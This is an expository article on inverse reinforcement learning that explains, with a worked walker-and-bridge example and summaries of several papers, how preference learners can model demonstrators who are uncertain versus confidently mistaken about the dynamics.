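# Telling an uncertain demonstrator from a confidently mistaken one when inferring preferences

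## Why inferring preferences requires a model of belief

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from a record of what they do, such as a driver's steering or a commuter's choice of streets. The person, animal or program whose behavior is recorded is the demonstrator, and the algorithm that infers their preferences is the preference learner. It outputs a reward, which assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the demonstrator values it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

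In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour, hence the name. Engineers want this because many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, have no obvious reward to write down, unlike chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use, a Google Maps project that fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists use the same kind of inference to predict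 behaviour under untried policies, such as a much lower Danish tax on new cars.

In all these uses, the reward has to remain accurate in circumstances where nobody has yet watched the demonstrator act, which is difficult to ensure without knowing what the demonstrator believed. Suppose a commuter turns into a jammed street. She may like the street, or she may not have known about the jam. If she didn't know, she may have been aware that the street could be jammed and taken the chance, or she may have been certain that it was clear. The record shows the same turn in every case, but a navigation program would have to distinguish between these cases to help her tomorrow.

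### States, actions and noisy choice

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, such as the places a walker can stand, and a set of actions available in each state. Its dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP also has a reward R(s, a) and often a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

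To choose well, a planner needs to know what each action is worth once its consequences are counted. That quantity, Q, combines the reward now with the value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′. Reinforcement learning uses a reward to find a policy, whereas IRL infers the reward from samples of the policy, given the states, actions and dynamics.

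A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. Real people do not, and if a model gave every inferior action a probability of zero, a single slip would refute it. Most preference learners therefore assume softmax choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))

Here the sum runs over all the available actions a′. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes α as a noise parameter, with random choice at α = 0 and perfect maximisation as α goes to infinity. For a given α, the choice probabilities depend only on the differences in Q between actions. With α = 1, an action whose Q is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one whose Q is higher by 3 is about 20 times as likely.

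Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula separately and interpreted it differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. Economists assume that the person always takes the best action, but that the observer can't see everything that makes it best. In the IRL interpretation, the demonstrator's policy is itself random. Neither interpretation deals well with a mistake that someone repeats because it has a cause. Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A preference learner that models only random error can predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

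### Reward and belief in a single action

The formula for Q contains both a reward and a set of dynamics. The demonstrator chooses actions according to the dynamics they believe in, called the internal dynamics, which may differ from the real ones. An action therefore reflects both reward and belief, and as Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans point out in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, nobody observes either directly.

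Steinhardt and Evans's simplest example is a person who walks to a café that has already closed. If a preference learner assumes the person knew everything relevant, it will rule out the café as the reason for the trip and infer a preference for something else, such as going for a walk. Another example is a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. That person may believe the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation supports a different conclusion about their preferences.

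A preference learner always makes an assumption about the demonstrator's beliefs, even if it is unstated. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator knows the real dynamics. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) observed that most existing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms equate the demonstrator's internal model of the dynamics with the real dynamics. This convention is still current. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the standard setup, in which the preference learner has the true transition function and looks for a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal.

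Some newer methods, called model-free, don't specify the dynamics. They work directly from recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action, and the state that followed. Rawat and Rust argue that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. They treat what happened after each action as what the demonstrator expected to happen.

Assuming that people have full knowledge does no harm in some tasks. An expert parking a car knows how cars respond, and a person picking favourite photographs from a display can see all of them. The assumption is much less safe when people act on a partial view, as they often do. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined recorded conversations between programmers and AI coding assistants and judged about 47 per cent of the users' instructions incomplete or incorrect for the task. The assistants noticed the gap and adapted to it in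 only 19.1 per cent of those cases. In the paper's example, a user sees an error message about a missing module, concludes that a package is not installed, and asks for it to be reinstalled. The package is installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment. Anyone who read the request as a plain statement of preference would conclude that the user wanted a reinstallation. The 47 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with assuming full knowledge by default, although the annotation was exploratory and the figure combines incomplete instructions with incorrect ones, so it does not measure how often users were confidently wrong.

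*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how much a wrong default can matter in principle. It treats the link between reward and behaviour as a function, the "behavioural model", which depends partly on the dynamics. An algorithm that assumes softmax choice but has the wrong noise level is still guaranteed to find a reward that ranks all policies correctly. With the wrong dynamics it has no such guarantee, and may not even find a reward with the same best policies as the true one. This result covers a very wide class of behavioural models. However, the theory counts a reward that is slightly off and one that is wildly off as equal failures, so it shows that an error about the demonstrator's dynamics can spoil the inference, but not how badly in a particular case.

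### Two kinds of ignorance

A researcher who doesn't assume the demonstrator has full knowledge must infer the demonstrator's belief separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) lists three unknowns where the standard problem has one: the demonstrator's reward, the demonstrator's belief about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. This still leaves open which of two quite different forms the belief takes.

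A demonstrator who knows they are uncertain spreads their belief over several possibilities and plans with that in mind. A traveller who thinks the last train has probably gone, but is not sure, may ring the station before setting out or pack for a night away. Evans and colleagues represent such beliefs as probability distributions that the demonstrator updates on new observations. The standard mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner sees the state only through imperfect observations.

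A demonstrator with a confident false belief assigns all or nearly all of the probability to something untrue. Reddy and colleagues start from this kind of demonstrator, whose actions look poor in the real world but would be near-optimal if the world worked as the demonstrator believes. They mention hitting a tennis ball into the net, skidding on an icy road, and a classic finding in cognitive science that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how projectiles move. A driver who is confidently wrong about how ice behaves does not slow down to test the road, because the driver has no doubt that a test would resolve.

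Uncertain and confidently mistaken demonstrators differ in degree. A demonstrator who assigns probability 0.99 to a falsehood is still slightly uncertain, and a POMDP planner can start from a badly wrong belief. Much of the difference in the literature is in what researchers allow to change. Reddy and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's internal model of the dynamics stays fixed while the preference learner watches, which they think is reasonable for a user who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) notes that the vast majority of work on alternative demonstrator models also assumes a stationary demonstrator, and instead studies one who does not know the dynamics and is still learning.

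### A walker and a bridge

For example, a walker wants to reach a café across a river, and being there is worth 10 points to them. Each route subtracts points for time and effort. The short route, over a bridge, subtracts 2 if the bridge is open. If it is closed, the walker has to turn back at the bridge and take the long route, which subtracts 8 in total. Taking the long route from the start always subtracts 5. A notice truthfully reports whether the bridge is open, and reading it before choosing a route subtracts 0.5. The bridge is in fact closed.

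Let p be the walker's probability that the bridge is open. The expected value of crossing is 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p. A walker who reads the notice first will then take the better route, so the expected value of reading it is 7.5p + 4.5(1 − p), or 4.5 + 3p.

| Choice | Value if the bridge is open | Value if it is closed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set off over the bridge | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6p |
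| Take the long route | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Read the notice, then take the better route | 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 + 3p |

Taking the bridge instead of the long route gains 3 if the bridge is open and loses 3 if it is closed. We call this amount the stakes, g = 3. The arithmetic is the same whether we treat the state of the bridge as a hidden fact about the world or as part of the dynamics, which determine if stepping onto the bridge leads to the far bank.

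Suppose one walker is certain that the bridge is open, so p = 1. This walker expects 8 from taking the bridge, 7.5 from reading the notice first and 5 from the long route, so they skip the notice, set off over the bridge, find it closed, and end up with 2. A second walker is unsure, with p = 0.6, and expects 5.6 from the bridge, 6.3 from reading the notice first and 5 from the long route. They read the notice, learn that the bridge is closed, take the long route, and end up with 4.5.

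Both walkers have the same preferences, since the café is worth 10 to each of them and they mind walking equally. Both also think the bridge is more likely open than closed, so the difference is not that one has the facts right and the other has them wrong. But the unsure walker allows for being mistaken, and given the value of the café and the effort of walking, that is enough to make the notice worth reading.

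Under softmax choice, each walker's preferred option is still the most likely, but the walker sometimes takes the others. With α = 1, the certain walker sets off over the bridge about 60 per cent of the time, reads the notice 37 per cent of the time and takes the long route 3 per cent of the time. The unsure walker reads the notice about 57 per cent of the time and heads for the bridge 28 per cent of the time. A walker with the same reward who knew that the bridge was closed would head for it only about 3 per cent of the time. A preference learner that assumes full knowledge has no belief parameter p to adjust. If it observes the certain walker halfway to a closed bridge, it can only treat the trip as a mistake with a probability of about 3 per cent or change the reward, for instance by adding a reward for being on the riverbank.

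## The demonstrator who plans with uncertainty

The unsure walker reads the notice at the bridge because it might contain useful information. To infer that walker's preferences, a preference learner needs a model of how people choose when they are uncertain. The usual model is the belief-state planner, a demonstrator who assigns a probability to each possibility, updates those probabilities as evidence arrives, and takes future updates into account when choosing. This kind of planning is formalized as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

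### Hidden states and the belief update

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) defines a POMDP by adding three things to an MDP. The first is a set of observations z, which the planner receives instead of seeing the state. The second is an observation function O(z | s′, a), the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′. The third is a starting distribution b₀, which gives the probability of each initial state.

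In principle the planner could base each choice on the full history of past actions and observations, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. A belief b, in which b(s) is the probability that the state is now s, summarises everything in the history that bears on the choice. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a)

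The sum over the old states s gives the probability of each new state after the action. The factor O then shifts probability toward states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of observing z, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the notice is right only 85 per cent of the time. For the walker with p = 0.6, a notice reading "open" raises the probability that the bridge is open to 0.85 × 0.6 / (0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4), or about 0.89. A notice reading "closed" lowers it to about 0.21. The truthful notice in the original example moves it to 1 or 0. A walker who starts at p = 1 stays there whatever the unreliable notice reads, because the formula multiplies the term for a closed bridge by a prior probability of zero.

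### Planning over beliefs

A belief-state planner chooses an action for each belief, as an ordinary planner does for each state. The value V(b) of holding belief b satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(z | b, a) V(b′) ]

The first sum, over states, is the immediate reward that the planner expects from action a. The second, over observations, adds up the values of the beliefs b′ that would follow each possible observation z, weighted by the probability of z. The maximum selects the best action.

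The reward R has no term for knowledge. At the bridge, reading the notice enters R only as a penalty of 0.5, and the benefit comes entirely through V(b′). For the walker with p = 0.6, the truthful notice gives a 0.6 chance of learning that the bridge is open, which is worth 8, and a 0.4 chance of learning that it is closed, which is worth 5. The average is 6.8, or 6.3 after subtracting the penalty, compared with 5.6 for setting off without reading it. Reading the notice that is right 85 per cent of the time is still slightly better than setting off, at 5.85 after the penalty.

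Reading helps because the walker can choose a different route for each of the two beliefs that could result. It doesn't make the walker more hopeful on average, since the two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the old one. The average value of taking the best route for each belief is at least as high as that of taking one route for both, and it is higher only if some observation would change the choice.

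An uncertain demonstrator may do best to gather information several times before acting, as in the Tiger problem, a standard test case that Choi and Kim use. A tiger stands behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gains 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. At even odds, the expected reward for opening a door is −45. After one sound the odds are 85 to 15, and the expected reward for opening the better door is still −6.5. A second sound from the same side raises the probability to about 97 per cent and the expected reward to 6.7. With Choi and Kim's discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is to keep listening until one side is two sounds ahead. A preference learner who ignored the demonstrator's beliefs would see only someone who repeatedly loses 1 without opening a door.

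### Unknown rules as hidden states

A demonstrator can also be unsure of the dynamics. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process deals with this by treating the unknown rule as a hidden part of the state that never changes. If k labels the candidate rules, the full state is the pair (s, k). An action moves s according to the dynamics Tₖ and leaves k alone. The demonstrator sees s but not k, so their belief is about k, and whatever happens after an action is evidence:

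b′(k) = Tₖ(s′ | s, a) b(k) / Σ Tⱼ(s′ | s, a) b(j)

The sum runs over all candidate rules j. Every action now also tests the rules, whether or not the demonstrator intended it to.

In the bridge example, the unknown rule is that crossing works, and the walker gives it probability p. One attempt shows whether it is true, so the earlier calculation still holds for a single trip.

The walker's choice can change if they will make the trip again. Suppose there is no notice and p = 0.4. For one trip, trying the bridge is worth 4.4 and the long route 5, so the walker takes the long route. For two trips, trying the bridge first is worth 16 if crossing works and 7 if it doesn't (2 for the failed attempt and 5 for the long route next time). That averages 10.6, against 10 for taking the long route twice, so the walker tries the bridge. For n trips, without discounting, trying the bridge first is better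 whenever p is above 1/(n + 1). Someone who expects to go to the café nine times should try the bridge even if they think the chance of it working is only slightly more than one in ten.

A preference learner given only the first attempt, and modelling it as a single trip, would wrongly infer that the walker thought the bridge was probably open, or that the walker liked bridges.

The unknown rule can also be a probability. Suppose the bridge has the same probability of being open each day, independently of other days, and the walker at first considers every value of that probability equally likely. After m open days and n closed ones, the walker's probability that it will be open tomorrow is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). Three open days and one closed day give 4/6, or about 0.67. The walker then plans using their location and the two counts. Since the walker's probability never reaches 0 or 1, they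 never become certain whether the bridge will be open.

### Inferring a reward from a belief-state planner

Choi and Kim inferred reward from behaviour in this model because they considered the usual assumption of an "omniscient agent" too strong. Their preference learner receives the whole POMDP except the reward: the states, actions, observations, dynamics, observation function, starting distribution and discount factor. It also receives either the expert's complete policy or a set of recorded trajectories. Complete policies exist in practice. For example, engineers may have written the rules of a spoken dialogue system by hand without working out how those rules weigh successful calls, failed calls and requests for more information from the caller.

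When the data are trajectories, the preference learner first reconstructs what the expert believed at each moment. It starts from the prior b₀ and applies Bayes' rule to each recorded action and observation in turn. Given the prior, dynamics and observation function, the record determines every later belief.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s, a), where a feature φᵢ might mark dangerous places or successful crossings, and the task is to find the weights wᵢ. The preference learner uses the reconstructed beliefs to work out how much of each feature the expert expected at each choice. It adds these amounts up over each trajectory, discounting later steps, and averages the totals over the trajectories. A walker with p = 0.6 who sets off over the bridge counts as choosing 0.6 of a successful crossing, even if the bridge turns out to be closed, so the method does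 not treat the failed crossing as something the walker chose.

The preference learner then searches for weights in a loop. It guesses some weights, solves the POMDP for the best policy under them, and computes that policy's feature totals. Next it chooses new weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It stops when the margin is negligible or the iterations run out, and returns the weights whose policy came closest to the expert's feature totals. Choi and Kim justify this with a bound showing that two policies with similar feature totals must also have similar values under any weights of limited size, including the true ones.

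The tests used five small problems with 2,000 trajectories each. In the Tiger problem, the recovered reward led to a policy worth 1.93 under the true reward, the same as the expert's. The hardest problem was Rock Sample, in which a rover decides which rocks to collect using a noisy long-range sensor. The expert's policy there was worth 21.11. The learned policy was worth 20.05 when the features matched the structure of the true reward, and 17.83 when the preference learner had 1,024 features to choose from. With the larger set, a variant that compared the values of policies instead of their feature totals learned a policy worth −26.42.

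In all of these tests, the expert was a program following a policy computed for the same POMDP that the preference learner had been given, so its beliefs were the ones the method attributed to it. The results are therefore evidence that the search for a reward can work when the model of belief is right, but they do not show whether the model suits people.

Even with the right beliefs, the behaviour does not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is always consistent with the record. Choi and Kim avoid it by adding preferences, such as one for rewards with few non-zero entries. They also show that a reward's numerical closeness to the true one is a poor guide to the quality of the policy it produces. In the Tiger problem, cutting the prize from 10 to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged. Changing the reward for listening from −1 to +3.05 stays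 slightly closer to the true reward by ordinary distance, but the best policy changes and its true value drops from 1.93 to 1.02.

The Heaven/Hell problem is more troubling for anyone who wants to infer preferences from the result. A traveller must reach one of two places without knowing which is heaven and which is hell, and can first visit a priest who knows. The true reward is +1 for heaven and −1 for hell. When Choi and Kim gave the preference learner the expert's complete policy, it returned a reward of +1 for particular moves in particular cells, which together traced the expert's route to the priest and then to heaven. An optimal planner with this reward does as well as the expert in the original maze. But the reward describes the route more than it describes what the traveller wanted, and if the priest moved, it could send the traveller to the wrong place.

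### When the prior is unknown

Choi and Kim's method uses the starting distribution b₀ as both the real probability of each initial state and the expert's prior. It also assumes that the expert knows the real dynamics and observation function. This is still a form of rational expectations, because the expert can be uncertain about the state but knows the correct probabilities. When the expert gives something a 60 per cent chance, it is true 60 per cent of the time.

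*Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (Makino, 2012) relaxes a different part of the assumption. The program watching the expert is not given the POMDP's parameters and infers them from the expert's choices. Those choices are evidence about the parameters because the expert is assumed to know the true model and act optimally on it. If the expert's model were wrong, the same method would infer parameters that match the expert's false beliefs rather than the world.

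To see what happens when the preference learner does not know the prior, let G be the walker's gain from taking the bridge instead of the long route if it is open, and L the loss if it is closed. Both have been 3 so far. Compared with the long route, setting off over the bridge is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and reading the truthful notice is worth pG − 0.5. The belief and the reward enter these expressions only through the products pG and (1 − p)L, so very different walkers can behave identically:

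| Walker's probability that the bridge is open | Gain if open (G) | Loss if closed (L) | Value of setting off, relative to the long route | Value of reading the notice, relative to the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 12 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The middle row is the unsure walker from the original example. Under softmax choice, the walkers in the other two rows make each first choice exactly as often as this one does. First choices alone, however many we observe, therefore cannot distinguish a doubtful walker who would gain a lot from the bridge from a confident one who dreads having to turn back.

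The same trade-off holds over any number of steps when the unknown is a rule that never changes. A policy's value is then its average reward across the candidate rules, weighted by their prior probabilities. If a preference learner halves the prior on one rule, doubles every reward earned under it, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, all policies keep their ranking. A learner that doesn't know the demonstrator's prior therefore has to restrict the reward in some way. Here, a map could supply the restriction if the learner assumes that a minute of walking is equally undesirable on every route, because the distances would then fix the ratio of G to L.

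Later choices can also help distinguish between values of G. Once the walker has read that the bridge is open, p no longer matters, and under softmax choice the walker takes the bridge 99.8 per cent of the time if G = 6, 95 per cent if G = 3 and 88 per cent if G = 2. These rates differ only because the walker makes occasional mistakes. A perfect planner would take the bridge every time in all three cases, so its choice would not help distinguish them.

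Even with a free prior, some beliefs don't fit the walker's behavior. If p = 1, reading the notice is worse than setting off by exactly the cost of reading, whatever G and L are. Deliberately reading it is therefore evidence that the walker was uncertain, though it doesn't show how uncertain.

### Task-guided inference

The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two problems that are both called partial observability: the expert's own observations may be incomplete, or the learner may see only part of the demonstration. The two can occur together, and the expert may know more than the learner.

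In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues measured the effect of such a gap in knowledge. Like Choi and Kim, they take the dynamics and observation function as known and rebuild the expert's beliefs with Bayes' rule. They replace the widest-margin criterion because it works poorly with imperfect demonstrations. Instead, they select the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature totals. This is the policy whose choices are as random as the match allows, given only what has happened so far. The program adjusts the weights step by step until the totals agree.

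The "task guidance" is an extra rule, written in temporal logic, that the learned policy must satisfy with at least a given probability. In the Maze problem, a traveller who sees only the walls around the current cell has to find the exit. The rule is to avoid the trap cells with a probability of at least 0.9. Djeumou and colleagues collected ten trajectories from an expert program that had access to its exact position and ten from one that had the same limited view as the learner. The two experts scored almost the same, 48.22 and 47.83 respectively.

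The policies the program learned from them differed much more. Without the extra rule about trap cells, a policy that reacted only to the current observation earned 57 per cent less when the demonstrations came from the fully informed expert, and a policy with ten memory states earned 18 per cent less. With the rule, performance barely changed.

The choice of belief model matters here because a method that reconstructs beliefs from limited observations attributes to the informed expert doubts that the expert never had. But the 57 per cent is a loss in the performance of the learned policy, which also had to act on a limited view, so it does not measure the error in the inferred reward alone. The effect of the extra rule also needs careful interpretation, because the rule states part of what the expert wanted and so makes a preference learner depend less on its model of the expert's beliefs.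 In Avoid, a game about reaching an exit undetected, the program failed to learn the task at all without such a rule.

The extended version, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), added a simulated ground vehicle in a village with roads, grass and gravel. A person steered it to a destination ten times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel, but often crossed gravel anyway. In the POMDP, which had 3,350 states, the vehicle could see four grid cells around itself and identified the terrain correctly with probability 0.9. The policy learned with a rule against driving on gravel before reaching the goal avoided the gravel and reached a target, while the policy learned without the rule did not avoid it.

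This is the only one of these experiments with a human demonstrator, and the belief it attributes to the demonstrator has the least support. The four cells and the 0.9 describe the vehicle's sensors. The experiment didn't measure what the driver saw or believed, so its data can't distinguish a driver who misjudged the terrain from one who didn't much mind gravel.

### The cost of exact planning

Each of these methods must repeatedly solve a POMDP to find out what a demonstrator with a given reward would do, and this step takes most of the computation. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, but a POMDP policy has to cover a continuum of beliefs. Djeumou and colleagues note that the best policy may require unlimited memory of past observations. Exact planning is intractable in general. Choi and Kim's programs spent an average of 79 per cent of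 their running time solving intermediate POMDPs, and the largest of their problems had only 129 states.

Having the expert's complete policy avoids that loop, but the preference learner then has to check that no alternative would have been better. For Heaven/Hell, with 20 states and 11 possible observations, the most direct of Choi and Kim's methods would have required comparing the expert with more than 4 × 10¹⁵ alternatives. They used a theorem from earlier POMDP research to reduce the number to 3,260.

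Djeumou and colleagues save time by not using exact beliefs in the planner. Their policies choose actions from the current observation and a small number of memory states, and their solver improves such a policy through a series of linear approximations. They compared it with SARSOP, a leading solver that plans over beliefs. When they raised the number of transitions in one pursuit game from 5,021 to 7,041, SARSOP's running time rose from 14 to 81 seconds, while their solver's rose from 10 to 13. On a game with 36,361 states, SARSOP found no policy within an hour and their solver did. However, the policies from their solver can be worse. On the small Maze problem, they report a value of 39.24 without memory and 46.32 with ten memory states, against 47.83 for SARSOP.

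The approximation matters for inferring preferences because it becomes part of the model of the demonstrator. Suppose the notice at the bridge can't be seen from the point where the routes divide. A planner without memory has forgotten the notice by the time it could be useful, so under this model, reading it loses 0.5 and gains nothing. A preference learner using the model would conclude that a walker who stops to read enjoys reading notices. People also plan approximately, but there is no reason to expect them to use the same shortcuts as the solver.

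## The demonstrator who is certain of a false model

A walker who is certain that the bridge is open has no set of possibilities to keep track of, so a preference learner can model this walker without a POMDP. An ordinary MDP is enough, with the internal dynamics in place of the real ones. If T̂(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the demonstrator gives to reaching s′, the value of an action is:

Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

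The demonstrator plans with T̂, but the world moves according to T. A step onto the closed bridge leads to the far bank with probability 1 under T̂ and probability 0 under T. The demonstrator is certain about the rules, which may themselves involve chance. For example, someone can be mistakenly certain that a bridge opens at random on two days in three.

Such a demonstrator sees no value in information about the rules. Let b be a belief about the rules, z a possible piece of evidence, b_z the belief after seeing it, and Q(b, a) the expected value of action a under belief b. The value of the evidence is how much better the demonstrator expects to do by choosing after seeing it:

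Σ P(z) max Q(b_z, a) − max Q(b, a)

If b puts all its probability on one rule, b_z equals b for every z that the demonstrator thinks possible, so the two terms are equal and the evidence has zero value. If getting the evidence reduces reward at all, the demonstrator expects to do better without it. The certain walker reads the notice only because softmax choice is noisy, and raising α from 1 to 4 cuts how often it does so from 37 to 12 per cent.

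Precautions are worthless to this walker for a similar reason. Suppose that carrying a sandwich subtracts 0.3 and eating it adds 2 if the bridge turns out to be closed. Each walker multiplies the 2 by their own probability that the bridge is closed. For the walker with p = 0.6, that probability is 0.4, so packing the sandwich gains 0.5 on average. The certain walker puts the probability at 0, so packing the sandwich only loses 0.3.

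An MDP policy specifies an action even for states the demonstrator never expected to reach, such as standing in front of a closed bridge, but that action comes from the same T̂. If the walker could try the bridge again instead of turning back, this model would predict another attempt. It also predicts the same mistake on every later trip.

### Fitting internal dynamics to behaviour

In 2018, Reddy and colleagues published inverse soft Q-learning, an early method for estimating T̂ from behaviour. The method first uses demonstrations of tasks with known rewards to infer what the demonstrator must believe about the dynamics to act that way. It then uses those believed dynamics to infer what the demonstrator wants in new tasks.

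Their demonstrator chooses by softmax with α = 1 and plans with a smoothed version of the usual value, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a). If two routes are worth 8 and 5, the usual value is 8 and this V is 8.05. Substituting this V into the equation for Q gives the soft Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust derive the same equation, up to a noise scale, from the economists' interpretation of softmax choice.

A program can usually learn dynamics from recorded transitions by counting how often each action led to each result. This doesn't work for internal dynamics, because the record shows what happened, not what the demonstrator expected. Suppose there is no notice, and a walker going to the café sets off over the closed bridge on nineteen of twenty trips. A program that counts transitions will learn that crossing never works.

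To fit the walker's own dynamics instead, let q be the fixed probability that the walker assigns to crossing successfully. The bridge is then worth 2 + 6q to the walker and the long route 5, so softmax choice gives odds of exp(6q − 3) in favour of the bridge. The observed odds are 19 to 1, so q is about 0.99. This calculation depends on knowing the reward, because a larger gain from crossing and a smaller q could produce the same nineteen trips.

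In larger problems, each Q depends on later decisions, so the program has to search for Q and T̂ together. It keeps an adjustable Q for each training task, in the form of a table or a neural network, and a single T̂ for all of them. It then minimises this cost:

−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded choices, and π(a | s) is the softmax probability of each. This sum is small when the Q values make the recorded choices likely. The second sum is a penalty, weighted by ρ, on the soft Bellman error δ(s, a), which is the gap between Q(s, a) and the value that someone planning with the task's reward and T̂ would calculate. Without the penalty, the program could pick any Q that matched the record. The penalty forces Q to come from a plan, and since the reward is known, the program can change the plan only by changing T̂.

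When the states are continuous, no program can check δ everywhere, so Reddy and colleagues check it at a random sample of states and actions. They also restrict T̂ to predicting one result for each action.

Rawat and Rust describe an economists' estimator of nearly the same form, a log-likelihood minus a penalty for Bellman errors, but its likelihood also includes the probability of each recorded transition, calculated from the same dynamics that the person plans with. The walker's nineteen failed crossings would therefore pull q towards zero, and the estimator would have to explain the trips mostly by the reward. Reddy and colleagues include only the choices in their likelihood, so T̂ can depart from the real dynamics as far as the choices require.

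Once the program has T̂, it can infer rewards that it doesn't know. Suppose the same walker is equally likely to cross the bridge to a library or visit a bakery on the near bank, which is worth 6 once the walk is accounted for. With q = 0.99, the walker expects the library trip to subtract about 2.1, so the library must be worth about 8.1 to them. A preference learner using the real dynamics would assume that the trip subtracts 8 and infer that the library is worth 14.

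### Why one training task is not enough

Even when the reward is known, many dynamics can explain the same behaviour. If the program has data from only one task, the fitted T̂ can have every action lead straight to the goal. A user who wanders on the way to the goal then seems to expect each step to reach it.

Taken literally, this T̂ makes all actions equally good, so a softmax choice model would predict random actions. A program can fit a consistent user better with a T̂ in which only the actions the user took lead to the goal. In both cases, T̂ repeats the task's reward and contains no information about what the user believes.

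One remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks. If the walker also crosses the bridge on the way to a library and a chemist, a belief that the bridge leads to the far bank explains all three trips, but a belief that stepping onto it leads straight to one destination does not.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem that a policy covering a wide enough range of goals determines a model of the transition probabilities, within a bounded error. The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals, to produce a particular transition at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches between them indicates how likely the transition is. The theorem is about the environment's real probabilities, so it needs an agent that performs well in that environment. Given the same choices, a mistaken agent should instead reveal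 the probabilities it believes. Over ten attempts at crossing, the certain walker would choose "more than k" for every k up to nine.

Reddy and colleagues' other remedy is a prior that ties the internal dynamics to the real ones. They call it the action intent prior:

T̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a*) f(a* | s, a)

Here a is the action the user takes, a* is the action they would have taken if they had known the real dynamics, and f is the part that the program fits. Under this prior, a user may believe that the left button does what the down button really does, but can't expect a result that no button produces. This suits someone who has mixed up the controls, but it would not suit our walker. No single step from the end of a closed bridge leads to the far bank, so the prior excludes the belief that explains the trip.

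### Tests on simulated users and on people

Reddy and colleagues began with simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. Any square in a 7-by-7 grid could be the target, which gave 49 possible tasks. One simulated user confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, and another confused them differently in different places. The program received 1,000 demonstrations of each training task. The fitted T̂ became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew, and was much more accurate for the user whose confusion was the same everywhere. The action intent prior could help with that user, but had a mixed effect with the other.

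Reddy and colleagues used the consistently confused user in their experiment on inferring rewards. An IRL algorithm inferred a reward for each square, and they measured how much of the true reward a policy would collect if it were optimised for the inferred reward. They repeated this for ten tasks, with ten random seeds each.

When the IRL algorithm assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, it did not learn the reward. When it used the fitted internal dynamics, it learned accurate rewards from the same kind of demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues also tried a variant of the 2016 method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, which estimates the reward and the dynamics together. It did better than chance but much worse than fitting the dynamics first. This comparison is fair only where tasks with known rewards are available, because the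 two-stage method needs them and simultaneous estimation is meant to work without them.

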